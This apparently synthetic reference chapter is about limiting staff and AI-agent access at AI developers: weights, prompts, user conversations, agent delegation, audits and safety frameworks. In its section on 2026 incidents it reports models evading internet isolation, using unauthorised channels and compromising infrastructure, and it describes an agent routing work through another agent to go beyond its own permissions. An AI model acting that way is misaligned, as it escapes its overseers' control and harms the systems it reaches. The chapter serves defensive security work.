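- It would add checks to ensure that employees can't change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI didn't explain how the person got around the review. It also didn't disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

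xAI blamed the July incident on a faulty update instead of a rogue employee. The update, to code that feeds into the bot, brought back old instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

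Read-only access by default would have been more likely to prevent the May incident than the others, but whether it would have worked depends on how the person made the change, which xAI didn't disclose. If they edited the live prompt directly, a rule that only the pipeline can write to it would have stopped them. If they used an administrator's power to skip the review, xAI would have had to restrict that power too. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, the default wouldn't have helped.

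The default probably wouldn't have prevented the February change, because the reviewers missed it. The July update needed better testing and a gradual release.

Wide viewing helped in February, when users could read xAI's prompt and found the instruction before the company acted on it. xAI promised in May to publish its prompts, but bad instructions still reached the live bot in July through another piece of code. Viewers should therefore be able to see all the instructions that the live service sends to the model, since the official prompt file may not contain them all.

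### When read-only access is risky

Some things are dangerous to show people even if they can't change them, and the main example is a model's weights. After release, the company has to put the weights on every group of machines that serves the model. A cloud provider's ready-made "read-only" role may cover every stored file in an account, so a company that gives product analysts this role to let them see some charts may also be giving them access to the weights.

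Configuration files can turn read access into write access. If a configuration file contains a database password, anyone with read access can use the password to log in and change the data. Passwords should be kept in a key management service instead, as on the training cluster.

Logs are a privacy risk because users paste medical records, contracts and passwords into conversations, and automatic redaction will miss some of them. The exact settings of a safety classifier are also sensitive because they could help someone word a harmful request to get past the classifier.

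The invented company could sort its resources like this:

| Resource | Who can view it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and change history | All staff | Helps people connect a problem with its cause |
| System prompt | All staff | More readers can spot a bad instruction |
| Error rates, refusal rates and alert counts | All staff, with very small groups hidden | Contains no conversations |
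| Service settings without passwords | All engineers | Useful for debugging, with little to steal |
| Exact classifier settings | On request, for a limited time | Could help someone evade the classifier |
| Redacted records of single requests | On request, for a limited time | May still contain personal details |
| Full user conversations | On request, for a named case and a limited time | Contains personal data |
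| Passwords and keys | Nobody directly; programs retrieve them | Reading one is enough to use it |
| Weights | Nobody through a viewer role | Reading them is enough to copy them |

The rare repairs that require opening the weights file would still go through the separate list of 40 people.

### Who can read users' conversations

The best public information on what staff can see of deployed models concerns user conversations, because companies have to explain their privacy practices to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic describe staff access on their help pages, and Google describes it in the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft has published rules for the AI models it sells through Azure, its cloud service, including OpenAI's.

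| Company and service | When people may read conversations | Limits it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer services such as ChatGPT | To investigate abuse or security incidents, give support or troubleshoot, handle legal matters, or improve models unless the user has opted out | Only authorised people who need to know, with training first and a log of all access |
| Anthropic, consumer versions of Claude | When the user shares a conversation as feedback, or to enforce the usage policy | For policy reviews, only designated safety staff who need to know |
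| Google, Gemini apps | To improve its services, keep them safe and deal with violations of its terms | Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers |
| Microsoft, models sold through Azure | When its monitoring flags a request, or the request is part of a possibly abusive pattern | Reviewers look up single requests by number, on secure workstations, after a manager approves time-limited access |

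OpenAI's last reason, "improving models", is much broader than the others. It could justify reading almost any conversation from a user who hasn't opted out, whereas an abuse investigation starts with a particular suspicion.

Anthropic's list of exceptions is incomplete. Its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that if users let the company train on their chats, a small number of training staff can access those chats after Anthropic has separated them from the user's ID. Someone who read only the first help page would think fewer employees could see their conversations.

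Separating a chat from an account also doesn't make it anonymous, since people often mention their own name or employer. Google warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

Microsoft's rules are the closest to least privilege, because they limit which conversations a reviewer can open and require approval for access. If a customer's deployment is in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must be there too. Some customers can get Microsoft's approval to turn off human review.

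These are the companies' own descriptions, and they leave out important details. OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of authorised staff and Anthropic to "a small number", but neither gives a figure.

Strict limits make debugging harder. When Anthropic investigated the bugs of August 2025, its privacy controls prevented engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The company put more of the blame on its own unreliable evaluations, so the controls were only part of the reason the investigation took so long. It promised better tools for debugging the problems users report while protecting their privacy.

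### Debugging a rise in refusals

Suppose the invented company's model goes from refusing 2% of chemistry questions to refusing 6% one afternoon, and a developer has to find out why.

She can already see on the open dashboards that the model version hasn't changed for a week, so a new training run didn't cause the rise. The change history lists two edits shortly before it: a new line in the system prompt and a stricter threshold in a safety classifier. She needs to look at individual refusals to tell which edit caused the problem, so she requests a viewer role for four hours and gives the number of the fault report.

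| What she tries | Result | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Open redacted records of refused chemistry questions | Allowed, up to 100 records | Each record's number and the time she opened it |
| Compare the current prompt and classifier settings with last week's | Allowed, with passwords removed | The versions she compared |
| Rerun refused questions on a test copy with older settings | Allowed, but she sees only whether the system refuses again | The questions' numbers, the settings and the results |
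| Search for a user by name | Blocked | The attempt and the search term |
| Read a full conversation | Blocked unless she makes a separate request | The attempt |
| Download the records | Blocked | The attempt, with an alert to the security team |
| Change the live threshold | Blocked | The attempt |

Refusals have tripled, so about two-thirds of them are new. If she reruns 60 refused questions and restores only the setting that caused the rise, about 40 should get through. She restores the old system prompt first, and only three get through. She then switches back to the new prompt and restores the old classifier threshold, and 38 get through. The threshold is almost certainly the cause, and she didn't need to read any full conversations to find it.

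Redacted records won't always be enough. If the refusals happened only late in long conversations, for example, she might have to read a few of those conversations in full. She should start with ones that users sent in as feedback, because those users agreed to share them.

The role also can't stop her from photographing her screen, but the limit of 100 redacted records means that she couldn't take much.

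She can't restore the old threshold herself. She adds her results to the fault report, the safety researcher who owns the classifier decides what to do, and a serving engineer applies the decision through the pipeline. Meanwhile, users may get unnecessary refusals for another hour. The delay is worth it because the safety team may have tightened the threshold for a reason she can't see, such as a new trick for getting dangerous instructions out of the model.

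## Limiting the access of AI agents that work for staff

The developer who traced the rise in refusals could give that work to an AI agent, a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out by running commands and using other software. If the agent works under her login, it can open everything she can, and limits written for people don't account for agents.

Agents already do a lot of this work. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, reports that one internal agent system wrote more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. The figure is the company's own and covers only code. Microsoft warns in *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and permission systems.

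An agent often starts with its owner's access. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs with the user's permissions by default and "can do everything the user can do". OpenAI limits this access with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. In the default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the folder it is working in, and it has no internet access unless the user allows it.

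Agents also work faster than people and can run in many copies, which undermines limits designed for one person. The developer's viewer role let her open at most 100 redacted records. If she runs 20 agents and each has its own limit, together they can open 2,000. RAND's example quota has the same weakness. If each of the 50 account holders also ran ten agents, each with its own quota, an attacker who controlled all the accounts and agents could take the 1 TB model in less than two months instead of 20. A company should count an employee and all their agents against a single limit.

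A shared login also makes the logs much less useful. If an engineer's account copies a checkpoint, the security team can't tell whether the engineer did it or an agent made a mistake. A malicious employee could tell an agent to copy a checkpoint and then blame the agent.

### A separate identity for each agent

The alternative is to give the agent its own account and delegate permissions to it. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) contrasts this with impersonation, where the agent in effect becomes the user. Delegation matters more when agents call other agents, because impersonation then makes it very hard to trace who asked for what.

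OpenAI plans to use delegation. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, the job notice that describes replacing standing access, also asks the new manager to set up authorisation for agents. In practice, its requirements would mean:

- A person or system delegates permissions to the agent, which keeps its own identity.
- Each permission covers a particular action, such as reading one grader, instead of a whole system.
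- Access ends at a set time, as staff grants do.
- The logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf.
- Agents don't share passwords or keys with people or with one another.

A company also needs a rule for how much access an employee can delegate to an agent. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises that an agent acting for a user must stay within that user's permissions. A stricter rule gives the agent a permission only if the user has it and the task needs it.

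Suppose a reinforcement learning researcher at the invented company asks an agent to find out why the model's scores on some coding tasks jumped overnight:

| Action | Does the researcher have permission? | Does the task need it? | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the grader for those tasks | Yes | Yes | Read access for four hours |
| Run the model on those tasks | Yes | Yes | Up to 500 runs |
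| Change the grader | Yes | No | It can draft a change for someone to review |
| Run the safety evaluations | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Read the pretraining data | No | Perhaps | Nothing; a data engineer has to check |

With the researcher's own login, the agent could have changed the grader while looking for the fault, and that change could affect every model later trained with the grader.

An agent's credentials should last no longer than its task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gets a temporary key with limited permissions for each session. Anthropic can cancel that key without cancelling the user's login. Clinton goes further and argues that the environment in which an agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In Cowork's remote sessions, a separate program adds the real credentials to each request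 after the request leaves that environment. If hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent, it can't reveal those credentials. It could still misuse the connection, so the credentials also need narrow permissions.

Giving an agent a separate account doesn't always limit what it can read. On Windows, Codex runs commands under dedicated accounts that OpenAI created, so the computer can block their internet connection and restrict where they write. But OpenAI designed these accounts to read whatever the user can. This setup protects files from unwanted changes much better than it protects secrets, because it relies mainly on the network block to keep secrets from leaking.

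### When several people share an agent

The rule that an agent can't exceed its owner's permissions is hard to apply when the agent has no single owner. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent that works in shared Slack channels, where several people may give it instructions and it may keep working after they have all logged off. Claude Tag therefore has its own accounts, with a separate identity for each private channel. Administrators decide what each identity can reach, and cancelling an identity ends its access everywhere.

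This design can give people access they don't otherwise have. If the channel's identity can read a code repository, a member who can't open that repository can ask Claude to read it for them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work with a whole team.

Suppose 30 people share a channel with an AI agent, and only two of them may read a secret training recipe. If the agent can read the recipe, the other 28 can ask it what the recipe contains. Administrators can prevent this by giving the agent only the access that the least-privileged member has, but then the two people who work on the recipe need a private channel to get the agent's help with it.

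Anthropic plans to add a check on the person asking, so that Claude acts only if both that person and the channel have permission. It also plans to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Both changes would bring Claude Tag much closer to least privilege.

Agents can also combine their permissions. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents and let it read production logs, use Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, the company moved it to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, before the responsible person had arrived, the agent used Slack to ask a coding agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

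The first agent had no permission to change code, but it could message an agent that did. A company reviewing an agent's access should therefore include whatever that agent can ask other agents to do. Clinton recommends setting limits based on what an agent can reach and do, rather than what today's model seems capable of. Anthropic's limits worked in this case because the code still needed human review.

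### Who approves wider access

Some tasks need more access than expected. OpenAI (2026) describes how its staff use Codex, which must get approval for actions outside its sandbox. A user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A second agent can automatically approve low-risk requests, and high-risk ones if the user has given clear enough authorisation. Administrators set some limits that users can't override.

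People can stop reading agents' requests before approving them, as they can with staff requests. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. Its automated alternative to user approval fails to stop about 17% of "overeager" actions.

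The person running an agent can reasonably approve small extensions to its access within their own permissions, but they shouldn't be able to approve access they don't have themselves. Requests for that access should go to the component's owner, as they would for an employee, and should state that an agent will use it. For weights or user conversations, a second person should approve even if the employee already has access.

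### What the 2026 incidents add

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and August 2026 show that an agent may be able to reach far more than its permissions allow. They are poor evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work for staff would misbehave, because they happened during cybersecurity tests, in which models ran with reduced safeguards.

In July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. OpenAI reported that they compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models had no permission to do this, so granting them fewer permissions wouldn't have been enough. The isolation also has to hold against a capable program that is looking for a way out. OpenAI later reduced standing privileges on its clusters, which also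 limited what such a program could reach if one barrier failed.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth. All four happened in test environments that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that none would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

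On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that is more directly about permissions. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions they hadn't authorised. Permission to access the whole internet allows far more than most tasks need.

Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the July cases. It had already started a company-wide security effort in April, partly because its internal use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, but didn't publish how many still have that access. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work as part of the wider effort.

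Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Without such controls, one employee's settings could undo the limits on an agent.

### How much usefulness is lost

The main objection to narrow permissions is that agents are useful because they can work across many systems. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. It also says the teams that get the most from Claude Tag give it generous access from the start, because Claude can then combine a conversation, a document and a database query into one answer.

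Anthropic sells these products and didn't publish a comparison of productivity with wide and narrow access. Its advice is also less permissive than its argument, since the same post on Claude Tag recommends starting with basic permissions in a few channels, checking the logs, and then adding access one grant at a time.

A harder problem is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need. Wiesen rejected one of Windows' built-in sandboxes because it suits programs whose access needs are known exactly, while a coding agent may use almost any tool a developer would. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping to ask for access, and its owner may start approving every request.

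But limits on what an agent can reach can also make it more useful, because it can work with fewer stops for approval. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving it full access. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

A company can therefore set the limits by how sensitive each component is, without predicting every step an agent will take. At the invented company, agents could work freely on copies of their team's code, training charts and a small test model. By default, they would have no access to the weights file, user conversations or live settings, even if their owner did. These limits would probably cause few problems in ordinary coding. They would cause more for safety researchers, whose investigations often cover several components, so their agents would need to be granted access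 for particular tasks more often.

If an engineer on the 40-person weights list wants an agent's help to repair a checkpoint, the agent can write the repair program and test it on a dummy file. The engineer can then run the program herself during her four-hour grant. She has to review it carefully first, because it will have the same access to the weights as she does.

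## Checking whether access is really limited

A company can write a sensible role table, put an end date on most access grants and still be wrong about who can reach its model weights. Old groups, forgotten service accounts and passwords in settings files give people access that isn't in any policy. To find this access, the security team has to check the actual permissions and then try to get past them.

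### Five checks, in order

The team starts by exporting every permission from every system that keeps its own list, including the cloud provider, the training cluster, the storage and the code pipelines. The export has to show everyone who has access, directly or through a group. If a group can open a folder and contains a second group, members of both can open it. The export should also cover service accounts, AI agents and everyone who can request access. Somebody other than the administrators should run it, since a dishonest administrator could leave out a permission.

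Next, the team compares the export with current assignments. The staff directory, the on-call schedule and the list of people on each training run show who should have what, and any grant that matches none of them needs an explanation. Amazon automates part of this. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* says the company continuously updates its permission groups according to job-related rules and on-call status, and regularly audits the groups that control live systems. Automation doesn't help if the rules allow too much access, though. Linwei Ding's duties at Google, as the indictment described them, were so broad that comparing his access with them might have revealed nothing wrong.

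The third check compares the permissions people hold with the ones they have used, as the company did before it first removed permissions. This time the comparison covers the past 90 days, and anyone who loses an unused permission can request it again later. A few rarely used permissions, such as emergency logins, are legitimate and belong on a short list of exceptions. The logs also have to record file reads, which some cloud storage services don't do unless the customer turns it on. Even regular use doesn't prove that someone needs a permission, because people sometimes open a folder every day out of habit.

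After this paperwork, the team should request access that the system should refuse. A data engineer could ask for a checkpoint, or someone who left the Atlas run last month could ask to get back in. The team should also try to open the weights folder directly, without a request. The system should block and log each attempt, and any attempt to reach the weights should set off an alert. Few people should know about the tests in advance, since approvers who expect one will read requests more carefully than usual.

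The last check is to find out what one compromised account could reach. A tester gets an ordinary employee's laptop and login for a week and tries to get as far as possible. Suppose she starts as a data engineer at the invented company, with access to three of the eight components in the role table:

1. In a script that cleans pretraining data, she finds a password for the pretraining code. That makes four components.
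2. She submits a change to the code, and the pipeline automatically tests it on a separate machine before anyone reviews it.
3. The test runs under a service account that can read the reward models, so her change copies them to a folder she can open. That makes five.

Even a completely accurate permission export would not reveal this route, because it doesn't show that the script contains a password. The company should repeat the test from other roles, which may lead to different places. It can also leave a dummy checkpoint next to the real ones, so that a tester can prove she reached them without copying the weights.

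A program can run the first three checks every week. The two tests take more work, so running them every three months and after each major reorganisation is more realistic.

### Four measures, worked on 300 grants

Suppose the invented company exports all the grants for its highest-ranked components that were in force at any time in the past 90 days. There are 300:

| Type of grant | Number | Length of each | Never used in the 90 days | Total hours of access in the 90 days |
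|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short grants | 180 | 4 hours | 9 | 720 |
| On-call grants | 60 | 1 week | 21 | 10,080 |
| Standing grants | 60 | No end date | 45 | 129,600 |
| All | 300 | | 75 | 140,400 |

**People with standing access to the weights.** There are 32 people with standing access, though the company expects none, because the 40 people on its list are supposed to make a request each time. Of the standing grants, 14 open the weights. Eleven belong to named people, one to a group of 25 left over from a storage move, and two to service accounts. Four of the named people are also in the group, so the total is 11 + 25 − 4 = 32.

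The count of 32 leaves out 20 people who could also get the weights without asking anyone. The 30 people on the Atlas run can submit their own code under one of those service accounts, and only ten of them are among the 32, so the total is 52. The company should track both figures, because removing people's access to the folder lowers the first but doesn't stop anyone from getting the weights through a job.

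**The share of grants unused in 90 days** is 25% across all 300 grants (75 ÷ 300) and 75% for standing grants alone (45 ÷ 60). The standing-grant share is the figure to act on, because an unused four-hour grant is harmless once it has ended. The overall share is also easy to lower without removing any standing grants. If staff received and used another 300 short grants, it would fall to 12.5%.

The **median grant length** hides nearly all of the exposure. It looks short, at four hours, because more than half of the grants last that long, but standing grants make up 20% of the grants and 92% of the hours. Total hours of access is a much better measure, and the team can compute it from the same export.

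**Share of requests refused.** Approvers refused ten of the 250 requests for short and on-call access, or 4%, and granted the other 240. A low refusal rate is only weak evidence of careless approval, so the team should also measure how approvers handle its test requests. If the team sends 20 requests that deserve a refusal and approvers refuse 13, they catch 65%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, but even 82% would be poor for requests to access the model weights.

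Cloud security companies publish figures on unused permissions, but many of them sell tools for removing the permissions they count. Their data also comes mostly from ordinary business customers. Researchers at AI developers may use their access quite differently, so these figures can't establish how many permissions go unused there.

### What seven companies' frameworks say about access

Outsiders can't run any of these checks, so they mostly have to rely on what companies publish. The main documents are safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they manage severe risks from their models. Besides Amazon's, recent ones include Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI published its own *Frontier Governance Framework*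 in May 2026, and xAI's new framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

In the table, a dash means no clear statement. Meta's row covers what its risk thresholds require. Anthropic's row uses its May 2025 account of ASL-3 security because that account describes staff access in detail. Version 3.0 of its policy may contain different commitments.

| Company | Limits by component | Training environment | Time limits | Read-only access, or use without opening | Number of people |
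|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Engineers get privileged access only to services they build or operate | Clusters on isolated networks; staff need a hardware token | For visits to data centres; some permissions follow on-call status | Staff can fetch logs and run approved operations without logging in to live machines | – |
| Microsoft | Only core research, safety and security teams reach the weights of the most capable models | For critical-risk models, probably locked-down workstations and limits on outgoing data | – | – | – |
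| Google DeepMind | General access management | Sandboxes for untrusted inputs, as one possible measure | – | Better-protected interfaces to unreleased weights | – |
| xAI | Roles and least privilege, but no components | – | Regular reviews, with no expiry | – | – |
| Meta | "Heightened access controls" for weights | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Separate rules for weights and for interfaces | Sandboxes with limited outgoing traffic | Regular reviews of interface access | Staff can use a model through an interface | – |
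| Anthropic | Two-party control for weights | Limits on how fast data can leave | Access to weights ends automatically | – | – |

The last column is empty for all seven companies. The table also lists no maximum grant length or share of unused permissions, so an outsider couldn't calculate any of the four measures for any of them.

Amazon gives the most detail. It separates the teams that run its data centres from those that run the software, and narrows access further within each team. For some core services, it has removed human access to the machines entirely. Where staff may still need emergency access, they have to pass checks first, and some sensitive actions set off an alarm. But most of this describes Amazon's cloud as a whole. For model development, Amazon says that engineers and data scientists must belong to the correct permission groups, but doesn't say how many people those groups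 contain.

As with the OECD filings, a dash is weak evidence that a company lacks a limit. Microsoft told the OECD in April 2025 that it uses just-in-time access, but the security section of its 2026 framework doesn't mention time limits. Microsoft seems unlikely to have dropped them.

Google DeepMind's framework has become somewhat stricter about insiders. For models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, it now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks for people with sensitive access. At level 3, the company may also prevent any one person from getting access alone. Because both provisions say "may", it is hard to check whether the company is following them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety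 Framework v3.1* describes the new level as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

xAI comes closest to using this reference's vocabulary. It names least privilege, role-based authorisation and regular reviews in a single sentence, about protecting its AI services along with personal data and user content. A reader learns that someone reviews access, but not how often or whether they ever remove any.

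Meta makes a serious argument against tight limits. For its most dangerous category of model, it considers strictly limiting access to the weights "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more of the team has to work with the model. It draws the cautious conclusion that development should continue only once validated safeguards have reduced the risk. But the argument holds only if people who work with a model must be able to reach its weights. Redwood Research's view that most research could go through an interface suggests they often don't need to, although pretraining would be hard to move. For the same category, Meta also promises access controls only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets the company decide which controls are too difficult or expensive.

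OpenAI's entry on sandboxes relies on a second-hand summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Frontier Governance Framework shows how its practices fit legal requirements, and that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further. OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

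### How one study scored the frameworks

The largest systematic comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI finished in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

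The twelve included smaller developers. In the same month, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA alongside the seven companies in the table.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This combined score is higher than any company's own score because different companies do well on different criteria. For example, if one company got full marks for its access limits and none for its audits, and another got the reverse, each would score 50% with equal weights, but a company that copied the better half of each would score 100%.

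A company that wants to do better therefore has many existing commitments to copy, and it can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. But even the imaginary company misses almost half of the marks, so copying competitors wouldn't bring anyone up to the standard the researchers took from older industries. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

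Access limits are only a small part of this assessment. They fall under "risk treatment", which also covers safeguards against misuse by customers. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and the best-practice score was 54%. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not a grade for how well it controls access to its weights.

The study also measures what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and also that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by adding a paragraph on least privilege without removing any permissions, while one that ran all five checks every month could get no credit because it never mentioned them.

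The study shows fairly well that outsiders can't hold companies to most of these commitments. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may consider" are common, and they let a company decide for itself what to do, so it can hardly break the commitment. Without a number or a deadline, nobody can tell whether "regular reviews" took place often enough.

Several frameworks have changed since, so the scores are out of date. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, still wrote that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Its complaints were similar to SaferAI's, including missing numerical thresholds and a lack of genuinely independent audits in some cases.

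### Secrecy and outside audits

Companies have a reasonable argument for publishing little about their access controls, because the details could help a thief. A thief who knows that an alarm goes off when an account sends out 100 GB in a month can stop at 90 GB, and could also use the names of the 40 people with access to the model weights. Meta plans to publish an overview of its weight security with each model's safety report, but it will redact trade secrets and explain the redactions only where doing so doesn't create undue risk.

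Saltzer and Schroeder rejected part of this argument in 1975, in the same paper that set out least privilege. They wrote that the design of a protection system shouldn't be secret, because security should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard. On that principle, a company can safely publish that access to its weights takes two approvers and ends after four hours. The principle doesn't imply that the company should publish names or alarm thresholds, which are closer to passwords because an attacker who learns one can use it immediately.

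It is harder to judge whether a company should publish how many people have access. Disclosing that fewer than 50 people can request the weights would help a thief very little, and it would let outsiders make a rough comparison with RAND's caps. Disclosing that 900 people have standing access might well attract attackers. But a company with 900 also has the strongest reason to call the number confidential, so silence is weak evidence that the number is high, though the company may really be withholding it for security.

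Outside auditors offer a way around this because they can see the details in confidence. They could check the export against the staff list, watch the tests, and publish only their conclusions and a few rounded figures. This would also fit promises companies have already made. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to "show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, and Meta promises nearly the same.

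xAI already uses SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside accountants test whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The company largely chooses which systems to include, so an audit of the service it sells to customers may not cover its training clusters. Anyone who relies on such an audit should ask whether it covered the model weights, and whether the auditor tried to reach them from a researcher's account or only read the policy.

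The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. Other companies have committed to little checking, even by their own staff. In SaferAI's study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who raise far fewer confidentiality problems than outsiders do.

Auditors also create a risk, since a list of every badly set permission would be very useful to a thief. The company can apply least privilege to them too. They need to read the export and the logs for a couple of weeks, preferably on a machine that stays in the building, but they don't need to open the weights.

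California's SB 53 may make companies more reluctant to publish numbers as promises. The law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Giving a 51st person access would break a promise to cap access at 50 people, but probably not a promise of "appropriate access controls." Audited figures for a past quarter avoid some of this problem because they don't commit the company to anything. An auditor of the invented company could report that in September 52 people were able to get the weights without asking anyone, then check in December how many still could.
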